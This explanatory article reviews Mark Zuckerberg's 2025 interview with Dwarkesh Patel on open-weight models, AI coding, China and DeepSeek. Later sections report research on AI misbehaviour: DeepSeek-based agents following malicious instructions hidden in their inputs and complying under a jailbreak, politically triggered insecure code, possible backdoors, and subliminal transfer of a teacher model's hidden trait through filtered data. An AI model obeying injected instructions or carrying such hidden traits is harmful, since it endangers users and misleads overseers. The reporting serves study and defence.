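# Mark Zuckerberg's April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on open models, China and AI friends

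## What was the interview, and what plan did Zuckerberg set out?

On 29 April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a 75-minute interview with Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The occasion was Meta's Llama 4 language models. The two had talked once before, when Meta released the earlier Llama 3. Marquette University's archive of Zuckerberg transcripts lists the interview under its original title, "Meta's AGI Plan", and names Zuckerberg and Patel (2025) as joint authors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Patel's published transcript, *Mark Zuckerberg*, is now headed "AI will write most Meta code in 18 months", but Zuckerberg's forecast covered only the code for Meta's own AI research.

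On the same Tuesday, Meta held LlamaCon, its first conference for developers who build on Llama, and launched a separate app for Meta AI, the assistant already inside its other apps. It reported quarterly earnings on the Wednesday. Zuckerberg had given another interview on the Monday, Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. Earlier in April he had testified in Washington in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case, which sought to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Patel asked about Zuckerberg's relations with President Trump but not about the case.

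Zuckerberg and Patel spent about half an hour in total on the prospect of an intelligence explosion and the case for open models. They spent less time on AI companions, the Chinese company DeepSeek and ways of making money.

### Some terms

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its maker sets by training it on text. Meta let people download Llama's weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Zuckerberg calls this "open source", but "open weights" is more precise, because companies that release weights usually withhold the training data and code. Users of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, send their questions to the maker's service and don't get the weights.

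Reasoning models use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer. Zuckerberg thought they were the best choice for mathematics and coding, and said Meta was building one. For a consumer product, he preferred a generally good answer in half a second to a better one in half a minute, though he expected reasoning models and faster models to merge over time.

Distillation means training one model, usually a small one, on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Meta's planned Llama 4 Behemoth, with more than two trillion parameters, was too big for most developers to run, so much of its value would come from distilling it into smaller models. Zuckerberg said distillation could keep 90 or 95% of the intelligence in a model a tenth of the size, but he cited no measurement. He also liked that a developer could distil from several open models at once, taking coding skill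 from one and speed from another.

### Many labs, and Meta's place among them

Zuckerberg did not expect one company to build everything. He said Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, while OpenAI had recently leaned towards reasoning. He wanted Meta to focus on quick, conversational AI that people would talk to throughout the day, first on their phones and later through glasses. He guessed that this would be the most used kind of AI.

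Zuckerberg planned to make personalisation Meta's advantage. The company already knew what people looked at in their feeds and whom they knew, and it would add what they told the assistant. Meta AI had almost a billion monthly users, most of them in WhatsApp. Meta built the separate app largely because WhatsApp is not the main messaging service in the United States.

Patel objected that if the most valuable AI turns out to be a virtual co-worker, WhatsApp chats will not teach a model to do that job, and Meta's billions of users will be less of an advantage. Zuckerberg answered that the internet had produced both knowledge work and mass consumer apps, and that Meta's own engineers gave separate feedback on its coding tools. His second point answers the objection better, because Meta's users may not help it in both markets even if both exist.

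Meta kept to the consumer half of the plan. Alexandr Wang, who joined as chief AI officer in 2025, told Zuckerberg that the company's strength was personal AI, not work or code, according to 龙 in *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*. In August 2026 Meta launched a personal agent called Muse, the name it also uses for the models that succeeded Llama. By October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*.

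The other half did not last. Zuckerberg had told Patel that Meta was "not trying to build a general developer tool", but in August 2026 it released one, Muse Code. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) presented it as a challenge to both rivals. A week before the release, on the call recorded in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg had said that Meta needed coding tools for itself and, once it had them, saw a large market for them. Any lab that automates its own engineering could make the same argument, which somewhat weakens his view that labs would settle into separate fields.

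### "Pretty compelling", but slow

Patel then described the intelligence explosion that he thought other labs believed in. In this view, once AI can do all of software engineering and AI research, millions of copies could repeat the progress from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months, and the first lab with such AI would reach superintelligence first. Zuckerberg called the idea "pretty compelling" and gave it as the reason for Meta's "big coding effort". Patel asked why Meta should then bother with personal assistants at all, instead of getting to superhuman intelligence first and dealing with the rest later.

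Zuckerberg replied that faster thinking soon runs into practical limits that it does not do much to remove. A gigawatt computing cluster needs Nvidia chips, and each new generation of chips takes time to become stable. The cluster also needs networking, a building, permits and a power supply. People need time to learn what an assistant is good for, while its developers learn what people want. An assistant can also recall a conversation from two years ago only if it existed then.

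Zuckerberg gave an example from Meta. Some years earlier, a team he thought was the ads team had tried to automate its experiments on ranking, the process that decides which ad a person sees. The system was meant to review every past experiment, note what had worked, and propose new ones. But the team already had more good ideas than it could test. It was short of compute and also of users, because a reliable test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

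An example with invented numbers shows how 3.5 billion users can be too few. Suppose that 1% of people click on an ad and a change might raise that to 1.05%. By a common rule of thumb, each of the two groups in the comparison needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² people, where p is the click rate and d is the difference to detect, which is about 630,000 people here. If the change would raise the rate only to 1.01%, each group needs about 16 million, and 3.5 billion people are enough for only about 110 such tests at a time. Companies can fit in more tests by putting one person in several at once, but there is still a limit. A mature system also has only gains of about that size left to find, and on the July 2026 call Meta considered a 1% rise in one kind of conversion worth reporting.

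More ideas therefore don't help by themselves. If a team can run a hundred tests and already has three hundred decent proposals, an AI's proposal matters only if it is better than the hundredth best. Zuckerberg thought AI would reach that level "pretty quickly". He also allowed that in five or ten years AI might produce better hypotheses than any group of people could, in which case it would create all the value.

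The shortage of compute in the ads example also limits AI research, but the shortage of users mostly does not, since an experiment on a new training method doesn't need many people. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can answer that better researchers learn more from each experiment, and so get more out of a fixed stock of chips. The ads example can't show how much more. Zuckerberg agreed with the people he was answering about the direction of AI progress but disagreed about its speed.

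The July 2026 call bears on both parts of the argument. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that AI agents were now testing changes to how Meta ranks posts and videos, and that more of those changes had gone live in the first half of the year. She was referring to content, not ads, and didn't compare the agents with human engineers, but Meta had evidently accepted some of their proposals. Zuckerberg said there was still "nowhere near enough" compute for all the demand.

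### The forecast about code

Zuckerberg guessed that "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months" AI would write most of the code for the coding and research agents Meta was building to advance Llama. He meant an agent that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team", rather than autocomplete, which finishes a line that a person starts. At LlamaCon the same day, he gave a broader aim that AI would do half of Meta's coding by 2026, as Mauran reported in *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026*. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told him there that AI had written perhaps 20 to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories.

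The window opened at the end of April 2026 and closed at the end of October. Meta does not appear to have published the share of its AI research code that AI writes, which would settle the question. The related figures that are available measure different things.

The closest figure for AI's share of Meta's code comes from James Everingham, who used to run the company's internal developer tools. Agents at Meta came to submit 50% of all code changes, according to Zigler in *How Meta built the agentic infrastructure*. That figure covers the whole company and counts code changes regardless of length. It also falls just short of "most", and Everingham now heads a company in the same line of business.

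People Matters reported that an internal Meta document called for 65% of engineers in the division behind Facebook and WhatsApp to write more than 75% of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. The Scalable Machine Learning group, which sounds closer to the work Zuckerberg had in mind, aimed for 50 to 80% "AI-assisted" code by February, though a manager there said, "We are not tracking this via metrics," according to Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*. Code counts as AI-assisted even when an engineer is just accepting suggestions, so a group could hit its target and still fall short of Zuckerberg's forecast.

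The most informative figures come from a Reuters investigation of August 2026, described in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026). Changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure were up 220% on the year before. If people wrote no more changes by hand than a year earlier, AI produced at least 220 of every 320 changes, or 69%. That share is an inference, not a figure from Meta, and it covers infrastructure rather than model research. Still, AI was probably writing most of the code in at least one large part of the company when the window opened or soon after.

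It is less clear that the code was as good as he predicted. New or improved features that reached users rose by only 36%, while major technical and security incidents rose by 40% and the time employees spent fixing them by 70%. Incidents grew more slowly than code, so the average change may have become no more dangerous, but they grew slightly faster than the improvements users would notice. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives a reason to expect code to grow faster than improvements, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce and people then produce a great deal of it. Its author guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, an engineer's productivity would less than double. That is consistent with Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), in which Li reported in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30% since the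 start of 2025 and credited most of the rise to coding agents.

In July 2026 Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not advanced as fast as expected, according to *Mark Zuckerberg AI ajanlarının yavaş ilerlediğini söyledi* (Küstür, 2026). Other labs had reported much higher shares. In January, the head of Anthropic's coding tool put his company's at "pretty much 100%" (Nolan, 2026). That makes Zuckerberg's guess, if anything, cautious as a forecast about the leading labs.

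He had also told Patel that AI would, for the foreseeable future, create more demand for workers. His example was telephone support, which Meta has never offered because staffing it would cost $10 billion or $20 billion a year. If AI handled 90% of the calls, the cost might fall to a tenth, and Meta could afford to offer the service and hire people for the remaining calls. This reasoning holds for work that nobody does yet, but thousands of people already did engineering work at Meta, and there the company planned cuts. *220 Per Cent More Code* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts from the Reuters investigation that in January 2026 executives drew up a reorganisation that would have shrunk some teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May. The night before those layoffs, Zuckerberg called off a second round planned for November.

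### Who would pay

Patel doubted that advertising could be the main business of AI, because the world's digital ad market is small compared with the wages of everyone who works at a computer. Zuckerberg expected several business models, depending on what a service costs to run. Advertising suits services that are cheap enough to give away, and it works best with a million advertisers, because one of them probably sells something the user wants. Netflix's programmes cost more than ads would bring in, so it has to charge and reaches fewer people. Meta would similarly have a free assistant, which he was "sure" would end up carrying ads, and a premium service for people who wanted "arbitrary amounts of compute". Someone who needed a thousand software engineering agents might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars.

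By July 2026 Meta had launched the paid part, a subscription called Meta One, and planned several price tiers. Zuckerberg also had a plan he had not mentioned to Patel, to apply the advertising model to the agents that businesses use to deal with customers. Those businesses would increasingly pay only when an agent got results, and Meta would auction its scarce compute among them much as it auctions ad space. Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg said in October he expected Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. That would be a large change, since advertising supplied $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the last before Muse appeared.

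## Did his case for open models hold up?

In his case for open models, Zuckerberg assumed that Meta could make good ones, and Patel opened the interview by doubting this. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on user votes. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Patel put in the same class, seemed to beat it on several major benchmarks. Patel said there was an impression that the best open models had fallen further behind the best closed ones over the past year.

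Zuckerberg answered that rankings like the Arena's mostly measure things ordinary users don't care about, and that chasing them had led Meta astray. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he called a great model, wasn't near the top either. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", but the version Meta released wasn't tuned that way. He said Meta would judge its models by how much people valued Meta AI. When Patel objected that nobody could compare other companies' models that way, Zuckerberg said Meta might be able to test them in its own product.

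### Llama 4 and the Arena

Zuckerberg didn't mention that Meta had already entered the tuned version of Maverick in the Arena. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who used the released Maverick noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had favoured. In a statement on 8 April 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, the Arena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also copied, had advertised the entry's score of 1417 and credited it to "an experimental chat version". Meta had therefore disclosed that the version was different, but not what it had changed.

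An Arena user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had also privately tested many other versions on the Arena. They sampled the Arena's contests from January to March 2025 and counted the unnamed models from each company. Meta had 27 in March alone, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate vision ranking. Google came next with 10 on the main ranking. The Arena let a few companies test models this way without having to publish every score.

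Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the company where eight of the thirteen worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but they give conflicting figures, about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. They couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure what Meta had gained.

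The Arena disputed several of the paper's claims and said the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new users vote. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It also said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thought this missed the point, because a company could still enter dozens of models and quietly drop the weaker ones.

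Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but luck was probably a small part of Meta's high score. The scores of Cohere's identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. That is enough to pass a few rivals, but hardly enough to climb from a rank in the mid-thirties to second place. Meta had also tuned its entry for a style voters like, and fresh votes wouldn't remove any advantage from that. The bigger problem was that people couldn't download the model that got the high score. Zuckerberg was right that a company can game the Arena, and Meta's own entry was good evidence for it.

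Llama 4 looks mediocre rather than terrible on other tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 the research group tracked when Maverick came out, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Maverick scored 132, against 128 for a model Meta had released nine months earlier, so the new generation brought little progress.

Zuckerberg promised three more Llama 4 models. Behemoth would be Meta's first frontier model. "Little Llama" would replace the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the most popular model of that generation, within a few months, and a reasoning model would come out "at some point". Meta does not appear to have released any of them. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang, and began offering some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as *Life After Llama* recounts.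 Meta's new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, started over with the Muse models.

### Why build a model, and why give it away

Patel asked why Meta needed Llama if other companies were releasing good open models that it could use for free. Zuckerberg first answered that Meta wanted control over the model's design. It could fine-tune someone else's model but couldn't easily change the architecture or size, which affect how fast the model responds and how much each response costs. Meta had chosen the sizes of Scout and Maverick so that each would fit on a single server and respond quickly enough for voice. He was happy for a team to use Claude for a development tool if it did the job better.

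This is a good reason for a company of Meta's size to build its own models, but not to release them. Apple, for example, controls its own chips without publishing the designs. Zuckerberg's argument for releasing the models relied on a comparison with Android, Google's phone operating system, which began as open source, had no real open competitor, and "has just gotten more and more closed". He suspected that other companies were releasing open models mainly because Meta had made developers expect them. Before that they had kept their models closed, which he took as their "revealed preference". If Meta stopped, they might stop too, and Meta would depend on technology that its competitors controlled, as it already does on phones.

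The period after the interview roughly tested how open models would do without Meta, which released no new flagship open model between April 2025 and the second half of 2026. Other companies carried on. Three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, released leading open models in a single week in April 2026, and the best of these were 6 points behind the leading closed model on a combined index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In the United States, things went more as Zuckerberg had feared. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the best American open models had become "largely irrelevant" to anyone who needed the strongest performance.

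The Android argument was therefore wrong about the world but may have been right about American companies, though Meta's absence is only one possible reason for their weakness. Its longer-term warning could still come true. As of late October 2026, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Lambert noted that several makers of open models now demand a share of revenue from companies that resell them. Meta's own conduct also fits the argument poorly, because by the revealed-preference test Zuckerberg applied to his rivals, Meta preferred closed models as soon as it had a competitive one.

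### The licence

Patel thought Llama's licence might put developers off. DeepSeek used the MIT licence, which allows almost anything, while Meta made companies with more than 700 million users ask for permission. Meta also required products to display "Built with Llama", and the name of any model trained with Llama had to begin with "Llama". Zuckerberg defended only the permission requirement. He said Meta was spending billions of dollars on these models, and that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google wanted to sell them to cloud customers, they could talk to Meta first. He had heard complaints from "open-source purists" but not from companies refusing to use Llama, and said Meta would reconsider if that changed.

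That is a reasonable defence of a rule that affects a handful of very large companies, but the licence for Muse Spark Open, the model Meta released in October 2026, affects many more. Lambert reported that a company needs a separate agreement if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from the model, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs for distillation, the main use Zuckerberg had planned for Behemoth.

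Lambert expected many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He also said that licences had not so far determined which models people adopted, which supports what Zuckerberg said in 2025. But Lambert thought a complicated licence was an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

### The most used models?

Zuckerberg had predicted that 2025 would be the year when open models overtook closed ones as "the most used models out there", and he told Patel that this was "generally on track". He didn't say how he was measuring use, and whether he was right depends heavily on the measure. Download figures leave out closed models, since nobody can download them. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to both kinds of model, has figures for both, but they exclude people who use ChatGPT directly or run a model on their own machine.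 Counting people would have helped Zuckerberg's case most, because everyone who used Meta AI was using Llama, but they would have stopped counting as users of an open model as soon as Meta moved its assistant to a closed one.

The forecast probably failed, although no public figure covers all use of open and closed models. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that open models "will make up a large percent of global AI use", a weaker claim than that they had already become the most used. In October 2026 Lambert described demand for open models as accelerating as they became good enough to run agents. If he is right, much of the growth came after the year Zuckerberg had picked.

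### From open to closed, and partly back

"We build what we want, and then we open-source it," Zuckerberg told Patel. By 30 July 2025 he was more guarded. He wrote in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Meta released Muse Spark, the first Muse model, as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said the family would also include new open models. Developers who had built on Llama were worried. Meta was catching up quickly. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 43 for the first Muse Spark to 54 for version 1.2 in August, when Claude Opus 5 led with 61, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*.

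On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, saying that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on a user's own computer, and Wang said the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow.

Meta kept that promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The open copy had extra safety training, which Lambert thought had lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion at a time, and can run at home on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Lambert agreed that it was the strongest American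 open model "by quite some margin", but placed it behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

When Meta released its open model in October 2026, it already had better models to sell, although in 2025 Zuckerberg had described release as the normal last step in building a model. Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3, and a few days before the open release it had unveiled Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, both closed. Lambert put these two behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

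How far that left open models behind depends on the test. In September 2026 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that they were a little over four months behind, based on the length of the tasks that open and closed models could complete. A month later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder index, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and the best models with released weights scored 32. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 36. The announcement doesn't name Muse Spark Open, but if Artificial Analysis tested that model, as it had the other Muse models, its score was at least 26 points below that of Opus 5.5.

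The change of index explains much of that gap. The best open model trailed the leader by only 3 points on the old index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 12 on the new one. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as open although its weights weren't out yet. The new index relies mostly on private questions or answers, and a quarter of it is science. Open models may have scored closer to the leader on the old index because their makers had tuned them to public tests, or they may just be weak at science. On a set of scientific research tasks, the best model with released weights scored 13%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The difference was smaller on real coding tasks, at 28% against 46%.

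### Misuse and the balance of power

The most serious objection to releasing weights is catastrophic misuse, which Patel and Zuckerberg discussed in their 2024 interview but not in 2025. A company that runs a closed model can watch for dangerous requests, block the users who make them, and withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, and a skilled user can train away the safety behaviour. With most technologies, people can improve their policies after the first accidents, but that would be too late for the people killed if the first accident were an engineered pandemic.

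Zuckerberg gave his fullest answer in an August 2026 essay. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would find and fix the holes in their own systems. Defenders would also get more out of the same models than criminals, he argued, because they would have more computing power. He said that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, had recently relied on such models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. He thought the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, because nobody else could then check what those labs or their AI did.

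The argument is strongest for computer security, where the owner of a system can use the same model as the attacker and a patch can reach millions of machines in days. It is weaker for biology. In court each side needs one good lawyer, but a single person could release a pathogen and everyone else would need protection. Even if AI designed that protection quickly, it would take time to develop, make and distribute. Zuckerberg accepted that this risk called for "additional humility". He said that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he proposed tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. Both measures would help whether or not Meta released anything. He also wrote that if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy", but with open weights Meta could adjust only its future releases.

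Most of the benefits he described don't require open weights either. Meta could give everyone a superintelligent lawyer through a free service and still cut off the few people who used it to plan an attack. Open weights add a guarantee that Meta, or a government pressuring Meta, can't later take the lawyer away or change whose interests it serves. Someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse has good reason to want that guarantee. It exists because nobody can recall the model, which is also what worries the critics.

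The immediate risk from Muse Spark Open was probably small, because stronger open models were already available and attackers gained little from one more. That reasoning would no longer apply if Meta took the lead among open models, as Zuckerberg wants American companies to do. Under the policy in his essay, Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds and published detailed results with the model, but it released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

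## Was he right about China and Chinese models?

Patel pointed out that DeepSeek had less compute than Meta, yet its models were arguably as good. He asked how worried Zuckerberg was that China would win by building power supplies and data centres faster. Zuckerberg said China was bringing more power online, and that the United States would be at "a significant disadvantage" unless it made power supplies and data centres easier to build.

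He was right about the power. In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States about 50. Much of China's was solar and wind, which usually run well below capacity, so the gap in actual electricity is smaller but still large. He later supported the claim with a much less accurate figure, writing in an August 2026 essay that Meta published that countries like China were adding at least a gigawatt of nuclear capacity "every other week". That would be at least 26 gigawatts a year, nearly half of all the nuclear capacity China had in 2025. If he meant power of every kind, the figure is far too low.

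Power is useful for AI only if there are chips to run on it. Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that the United States and its allies were ahead in chip design but behind in construction, so his view of the race depended heavily on export controls.

### Export controls and DeepSeek

Zuckerberg thought the export controls were "clearly working in a way". DeepSeek had won praise for its low-level engineering, which he said American labs hadn't needed to do. He said DeepSeek had only the weakened chips Nvidia could sell in China, so it had to spend its time getting more out of them. He thought this was also why its models handled only text, while every other major new model handled images or voice.

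The first half of this is plausible. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China with slower links to other chips. It wrote its own low-level code to manage the traffic across those links. Any lab would want cheaper training, but this work suited the chips DeepSeek had.

The second half of his claim is weaker. DeepSeek released Janus-Pro, a small open model that reads and generates images, in January 2025, the same month as its reasoning model R1. Alibaba faced the same controls, and a month before the interview it released Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes in text, images, sound and video and can answer aloud. OpenAI had no such limits on its chips, yet it launched o3-mini without image input. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek was a small company that cared most about reasoning, which can be developed in text alone. Zuckerberg could reply that a lab with plenty of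 chips doesn't have to choose, and Janus-Pro was separate from DeepSeek's main models. So the controls are one possible cause among several.

DeepSeek's later models are consistent with the controls slowing it down, but they don't prove it, because nobody can observe how far behind it would have been without them. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of moving software between programming languages. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months.

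The engineering that Zuckerberg treated as a distraction may also have made DeepSeek's models cheaper to use. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 and cost 35% less. By the following spring, it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI is hardly neutral, since the commerce secretary introduced its first report by saying that "American AI dominates", so its finding in DeepSeek's favor is more credible.

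### Llama 4 or DeepSeek?

Zuckerberg said Llama 4 was smaller than DeepSeek's model, in the same range on text and ahead on images, so people would "generally prefer" it. He left DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, out of the comparison because Meta's own reasoning model wasn't out yet. That model never came out, so the omission of R1 mattered more than the comparison he made.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to CAISI. They started from a low number, and CAISI gave no figure for Llama 4, so the increase doesn't show whether people preferred DeepSeek's models to Llama 4. But when CAISI picked an American open model to compare with DeepSeek's, it chose OpenAI's gpt-oss, released that August, rather than one of Meta's.

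A good American open model could evidently attract users, who weren't simply choosing Chinese models over American ones. In its report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that after a month the model had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. That means gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it.

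In 2026 the best open models were mostly Chinese. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June, and CAISI later found that Kimi K3 was even better at cyber tasks. American companies also built on Chinese models. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) recounts that the coding company Cursor drew criticism in March for basing its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5.

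By August Zuckerberg had changed his assessment. He wrote in the Meta essay that foreign labs "currently hold several advantages" in open models, and attributed this to limits on what data American labs may train on. He opposed restricting access to foreign open models because it would leave Americans with worse AI. He wanted fewer limits on American labs instead. The data rules may well matter, but they don't explain why Meta released no flagship open model for well over a year.

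### Values and security flaws

Patel asked why it mattered that developers build on American models, given how easily they could switch from DeepSeek to Llama. Zuckerberg didn't dispute this, but answered that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world". He recalled that when Meta got an early Llama working in another language, which he thought was French, French people said it sounded like an American who had learned French. Its grammar was fine, but its outlook seemed slightly American. He said some models from China also had values built in, and that changing them took more than "a light fine-tune".

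Tests of Chinese models support the general point. For its 2025 report, CAISI asked models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. On a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

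Those questions were about China, so a model might just have different information about it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a better-controlled test, in which researchers changed only whether a request concerned China, another country or a fictional one. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse requests that involved mobilising people, even peacefully and in support of the government.

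Zuckerberg worried more that a model with ties to another government might write code with weaknesses that the government's intelligence services could use later. The closest evidence comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which tested DeepSeek's R1 on coding tasks with added details about who or where the software was for. The test used 30,250 prompts, according to VentureBeat. With neutral prompts, 19% of the code was vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Western models didn't show the same pattern.

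In one case R1 built a working app for Uyghurs that had no login checks and exposed users' data. The same request for a football fan club produced an app with much milder flaws, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, 45% of the time.

These results show bias and bad code, but not a backdoor, which is a weakness that someone plants on purpose, usually with a trigger that only they know. CrowdStrike thought it "seems unlikely" that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. It suspected that training to follow the party line had given words like "Uyghur" bad associations, which then affected unrelated work. A missing login check would also make a poor backdoor, because any reviewer can find it and any criminal can use it. Still, the tests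 show that a few words in a prompt can change how secure a model's code is, and a planted backdoor would rely on the same effect.

Some weaknesses make a model easy for outsiders to misuse, even if its maker didn't intend them. CAISI gave AI agents tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American models. Under a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results probably reflect DeepSeek more than Chinese models in general, since NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, found that GLM-5.2 may resist such attacks better than other Chinese open models. Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that no solid evidence had confirmed fears of deliberate backdoors. That is only partly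 reassuring, because a good backdoor would be hard to find.

### Can distillation be made safe?

Zuckerberg wanted developers to be able to distil from whichever models were best, so he needed a way to take a model's skill without its values or flaws. He thought distilling from ordinary language was "quite fraught". For reasoning, he proposed distilling only on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code. The data would then go through security filters, and experts would attack the finished model. He was "pretty confident" that this approach was secure, and thought a foreign model was unlikely to corrupt anyone "by solving a math problem in a devious way".

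Later in 2025, Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues cast doubt on that confidence when they described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then trained a student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, on the remaining lists without telling it about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

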